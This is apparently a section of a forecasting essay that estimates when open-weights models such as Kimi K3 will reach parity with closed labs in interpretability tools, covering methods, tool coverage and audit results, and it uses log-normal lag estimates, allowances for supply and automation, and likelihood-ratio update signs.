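*Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* is a public lens for Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab with roughly 950 billion parameters, about a third of K3's size. Fitting it took 18.6 hours on two machines with eight H200 chips each. The uploader calculated gradients directly through the model's 4-bit weights, so compressed weights are less of an obstacle than they look. Anthropic published the method on 6 July 2026, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* gives 15 July as Inkling's release date. A screenshot on the lens's page is dated 17 July.

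Like the lens for DeepSeek V4-Flash, this one shows that size alone doesn't prevent people from building simple tools for large models. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to study K3's internals, but it does little for coverage parity. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains that the lens shows which variables a model holds but reveals little about how the model computes them. Transcoders and attribution graphs are the tools for studying that computation.

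### Method parity

The log-normal formula doesn't work for tools that labs release with an open version on the day of publication, because their lag is zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Forecasting method parity therefore requires estimating both how often a lab releases an open version that day and how long outsiders wait for one when it doesn't.

NLAs and the Jacobian lens had open versions from the first day, while SAEs on Claude and attribution graphs didn't. Because the two that did are the most recent, a fair estimate of the chance that a new tool will have an open version from the first day is 60 per cent, slightly above the two-in-four record.

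For the rest, the interpretability record and the wider base rates give different estimates. Under the method-parity rules, the two measured lags are 63 days and at most 71 days, which gives a median of 2.2 months. The lags for the four techniques that labs published without code were 4.5, 6, 18 and 23 months. Their geometric mean, which is the right estimate of the median if lags are log-normal, is 10.3 months. The standard deviation of their natural logs is 0.80, close to the 0.86 used for K3.

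A simple way to combine the two classes is to average the logarithms of their medians:

ln(m) = w × ln(2.2) + (1 − w) × ln(10.3)

The weight w is the forecaster's judgement of how closely the interpretability record resembles the next case.

| Weight on the interpretability record | Median in months | Chance of an open version within six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 88% |
| 2/3 | 3.7 | 72% |
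| 1/2 | 4.8 | 61% |
| 0 | 10.3 | 26% |

A weight of about two-thirds on the interpretability cases seems right. They resemble the target much more closely than the wider class does, since a small open model is enough and most tools for such a model take little compute. But there are only two of these cases, and closed labs or their fellows helped with both. This weighting counts the wider class as one extra case.

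The chance that a single tool arrives in time is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.72, or about 89 per cent. The question resolves Yes only if every tool from that year arrives in time.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance for each tool | 89% | 92% | 95% | Calculated for 2027, then judged |
| New kinds of tool in the year | 3 | 4 | 6 | Judged |
| All arrive in time | 70% | 72% | 74% | Calculated |

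The forecast hardly rises because the longer list nearly offsets the faster copying. The 60 per cent estimate is the weakest input. If Anthropic stopped releasing open versions and that estimate fell to 10 per cent, the chance for 2027 would drop to 41 per cent.

The past record probably leaves out tools that nobody copied, which is a reason to lower the forecast, but coding agents make copying more likely, which is a reason to raise it. Both corrections are judgment calls, and they are roughly equal in size.

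### What could slow the supply

Coverage parity depends more on a few companies' decisions. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, nearly all the largest and best open-weights models of 2026 came from China, with Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron as rare exceptions. Few groups make interpretability tools for these models, and Goodfire is the only one with published SAEs for a model above 100 billion parameters. Most other toolmakers work on small models. For example, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs for Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters. If one or two groups lost interest, the lag for large models could easily grow. Lengthening the expected lag by 15 per cent is a reasonable allowance for that chance.

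OpenAI is now a large customer of Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes talks that began after the security breaches of summer 2026. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four outside assessors. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire's researchers will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. To Mowshowitz, this looks much like contract work. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, and experience with frontier models might improve its public tools. But the same specialists can't spend those months on Kimi K3, so this forecast lengthens the lag by 10 per cent, which is less than an acquisition would have justified.

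Meta's change of course has almost no effect on any of the three forecasts. Many open tools were built on Llama models, but Meta kept its 2026 model, Muse Spark, closed and announced a smaller open-weights model, Muse Glimmer, instead. Researchers can still reach method parity using Qwen or Gemma, and no Llama model was a candidate for the strongest open model of late 2026.

Licences are a moderate problem. Moonshot's licence for K3 is more restrictive than its licence for K2, and RedMonk reports that Alibaba put commercial limits on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max while releasing a 27-billion-parameter version under a standard open-source licence. Academic groups can probably work under either company's terms. Companies that sell interpretability services have more reason to hesitate, and companies are the most likely to fund expensive tools. But *Moonshot AI releases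 Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Moonshot also published some of the software needed to run the model efficiently. The net allowance for licences is another 10 per cent.

US chip controls could slow Chinese releases, but slower releases wouldn't clearly reduce tool coverage. The lag is measured from the release of the weights, and tool builders have more reason to support a model that remains the leader for longer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that limited computing power also makes open weights more appealing to Chinese developers, since other companies then host the model on their own chips. It is unclear whether the controls would lengthen or shorten the lag, so the estimate is unchanged.

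A ban would be more serious. Within a week of the release of K3's weights, the White House raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of the following week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models, according to RedMonk. If a ban has a 15 per cent chance of happening and would double the lag (both figures are judgements), the risk of a ban adds 15 per cent to the expected lag.

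Together, these allowances multiply the lag by 1.15 × 1.10 × 1.10 × 1.15, or 1.6.

### What automation could speed up

Falling labour costs have the opposite effect, and probably a larger one. Lin and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that building an interpretability tool often takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". In one project they describe, a user names a paper and a small open model, and a coding agent attempts the replication and submits the results for review.

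Software for large models is improving in the same way. Lin says AI helped build interp-engine, which runs DeepSeek V4-Flash at over 40 times the throughput of the standard library. The developers compared its outputs on more than 50 models with those of other software, and found errors in some of that software.

Individuals now attempt work that recently needed a team. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* contains SAEs that one contributor trained for all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. They are much narrower than a company's release, since each SAE was trained on only 110 million tokens, all of them code. *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder* is an outside reproduction of Anthropic's method on a far smaller model. Neither comes close to covering K3. The computing for a full K3 set should cost at most a few hundred thousand dollars, but engineering time and people willing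 to do the work are scarce.

Although agents can supply the engineering time, they can't supply a sponsor or make a company publish what it has built. The forecast below therefore includes a 30 per cent chance that agents don't shorten the lag for large models at all.

### Coverage parity

In this table, an AI-agent multiplier of 0.3 means agents cut the median lag to 30 per cent of what it would be without them. The third row shows the weighted average of the four medians after each is multiplied by the combined multiplier, using the updated weights from the K3 case.

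| | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for AI agents | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Judged |
| Combined with the supply multiplier of 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.16 | Calculated |
| SAEs or transcoders for every layer within six months | 5% | 16% | 56% | Calculated |
| The rest of the set also in time | 50% | 65% | 80% | Judged |
| Full set, if agents shorten the lag | 2% | 11% | 45% | Calculated |
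| Full set, with a 30% chance that they don't | 2% | 8% | 32% | Calculated |

Nearly all of the increase comes from the first row, for which there are no measurements. A reader who thinks agents will cut the lag to 30 per cent by 2028 and then no further would have reason to keep the 2030 forecast near 10 per cent. A reader who expects AI to take over most interpretability research before 2030 could defend a forecast of 50 per cent.

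This calculation would not apply if a developer trained the tools before releasing the model, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma 2 2B. Moonshot or Alibaba could do the same for a flagship model at modest cost. But Alibaba's tools cover only much smaller models, so there is no precedent at the required size.

### Result parity

No lag formula applies to result parity, because nobody has yet run the test that would establish it. The question is easier to forecast in steps. The first step is for somebody to report at least 100 audits, covering ten planted behaviours, on an open model with at least a trillion parameters. The audits of fine-tuned Qwen models were far smaller.

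Auditors could run the test with a lens, some probes and steering rather than a full set of tools. All three are affordable for a model of this size. Inkling would be convenient, but it is about 5 per cent too small. Planting ten behaviours and running the audits would cost the most, though AI agents could do most of that work.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
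| Somebody reports a large enough open test | 10% | 30% | 55% | Judged |
| The judges find it comparable with the lab's test | 50% | 50% | 60% | Judged |
| The open success rate is within 10 points | 60% | 60% | 60% | Judged |
| Result parity | 3% | 9% | 20% | Calculated |

If no lab publishes a newer rate, Anthropic's from May 2026 can serve as the comparator, so the chance of having none is small enough to ignore. The 60 per cent in the third row covers both low and high lab rates. The 10-point margin is easy to meet if the lab's rate is 15 per cent, but if it is 70, open auditors would need 60, which is probably out of reach without tools as good as the lab's. A stricter rule requiring two-thirds of the lab's rate would lower the estimate for that step to 45 per cent and the forecast for 2028 from 9 to 7 per cent.

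The judges' decision usually gets too little attention. Anthropic's audits used a specific model organism, a specific layer and an agent built on Claude. An outside group would have to copy these conditions deliberately, and a lab that wanted a fair comparison could help by publishing its prompts and scoring rules.

### The forecasts together

These are the final probabilities, rounded, with a judged range for 2028 that reflects how far reasonable changes to the inputs move the answer.

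| Target | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method parity | 70% | 70% | 75% | 45–85% |
| Coverage parity | 2% | 8% | 30% | 2–20% |
| Result parity | 3% | 9% | 20% | 3–20% |

The gap between the first row and the other two is more reliable than any single number. It would remain even if the weights changed a lot, because a model with 1 billion parameters can qualify for method parity but not for the other two targets.

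### Common errors

Of the five large models used above, only R1 has a published SAE. The easiest mistake is to count announcements as tools. Including Goodfire's private SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking and Fireworks AI's lens for K3 would raise the number of models with tools from one to three.

Forecasters also tend to treat the labs' tools as a fixed target, even though the labs keep developing new ones. Suppose closed labs publish two new kinds of tool a year, as Anthropic did in 2026, and each takes nine months to reach the strongest open model. The open model would then lack an average of 1.5 tools, which is the rate times the lag (2 × 0.75). A shorter lag would narrow this gap, but reproducing every tool on the 2026 list would not close it, because the labs would have published more by then.

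The standard tools can also change, leaving the list of required tools out of date. Neuronpedia announced in November 2026 that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. If neurons replace SAEs, people may stop training SAEs for new models. The 30 per cent probability of coverage parity in 2030 assumes that somebody rewrites the list by then.

The three targets are probably linked. Whoever paid for a full set of tools on a trillion-parameter model would probably want to test it, and capable agents would help with all three targets. Suppose coverage parity raised the chance of result parity to 30 per cent, and both together raised the chance of method parity to 85 per cent (both figures are judgements). The 2028 chance of meeting all three targets would then be 0.08 × 0.30 × 0.85, or 2 per cent, which is four times the 0.5 per cent given by treating them as independent (0.70 × 0.08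 × 0.09).

### Signs that should move the forecast

When a sign appears, a forecaster can update by multiplying the odds by the sign's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the sign is if the answer will be Yes as if it will be No. Coverage parity in 2028 has odds of 8 to 92. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 would change those odds to 24 to 92, or a probability of 21 per cent. All the ratios below are judgements.

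| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Change to the 2028 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer publishes a set of tools together with its flagship's weights | 5 | Coverage: 8% to 30% |
| Anyone publishes SAEs or transcoders for every layer of an open model above 500 billion parameters | 3 | Coverage: 8% to 21% |
| Anyone publishes an NLA for an open model above 200 billion parameters | 1.5 | Coverage: 8% to 12% |
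| Kimi K3.1 Pro has no public SAE by May 2027, six months after release | 0.7 | Coverage: 8% to 6% |
| The US bans its companies from using Chinese models | 0.5 | Coverage: 8% to 4% |
| Anthropic publishes a new kind of tool in 2027 that has no open version three months later | 0.3 | Method: 70% to 41% |
| Outside auditors report 100 audits on an open model above 100 billion parameters | 3 | Result: 9% to 23% |

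When two signs have the same cause, the forecaster shouldn't count both in full. For example, if Moonshot released transcoders for every layer of its next flagship on the day the model came out, that would satisfy both of the first two rows, and the forecaster should use only the larger ratio.

The date most likely to attract attention is 27 January 2027, six months after Kimi K3's release. The forecast probability that K3 will still lack a full set of interpretability tools then is about 99 per cent, so that outcome should barely change anyone's estimate. A public SAE for even one layer of K3 before that date would be more informative, because it would show that somebody had collected the activations and was willing to share the result.
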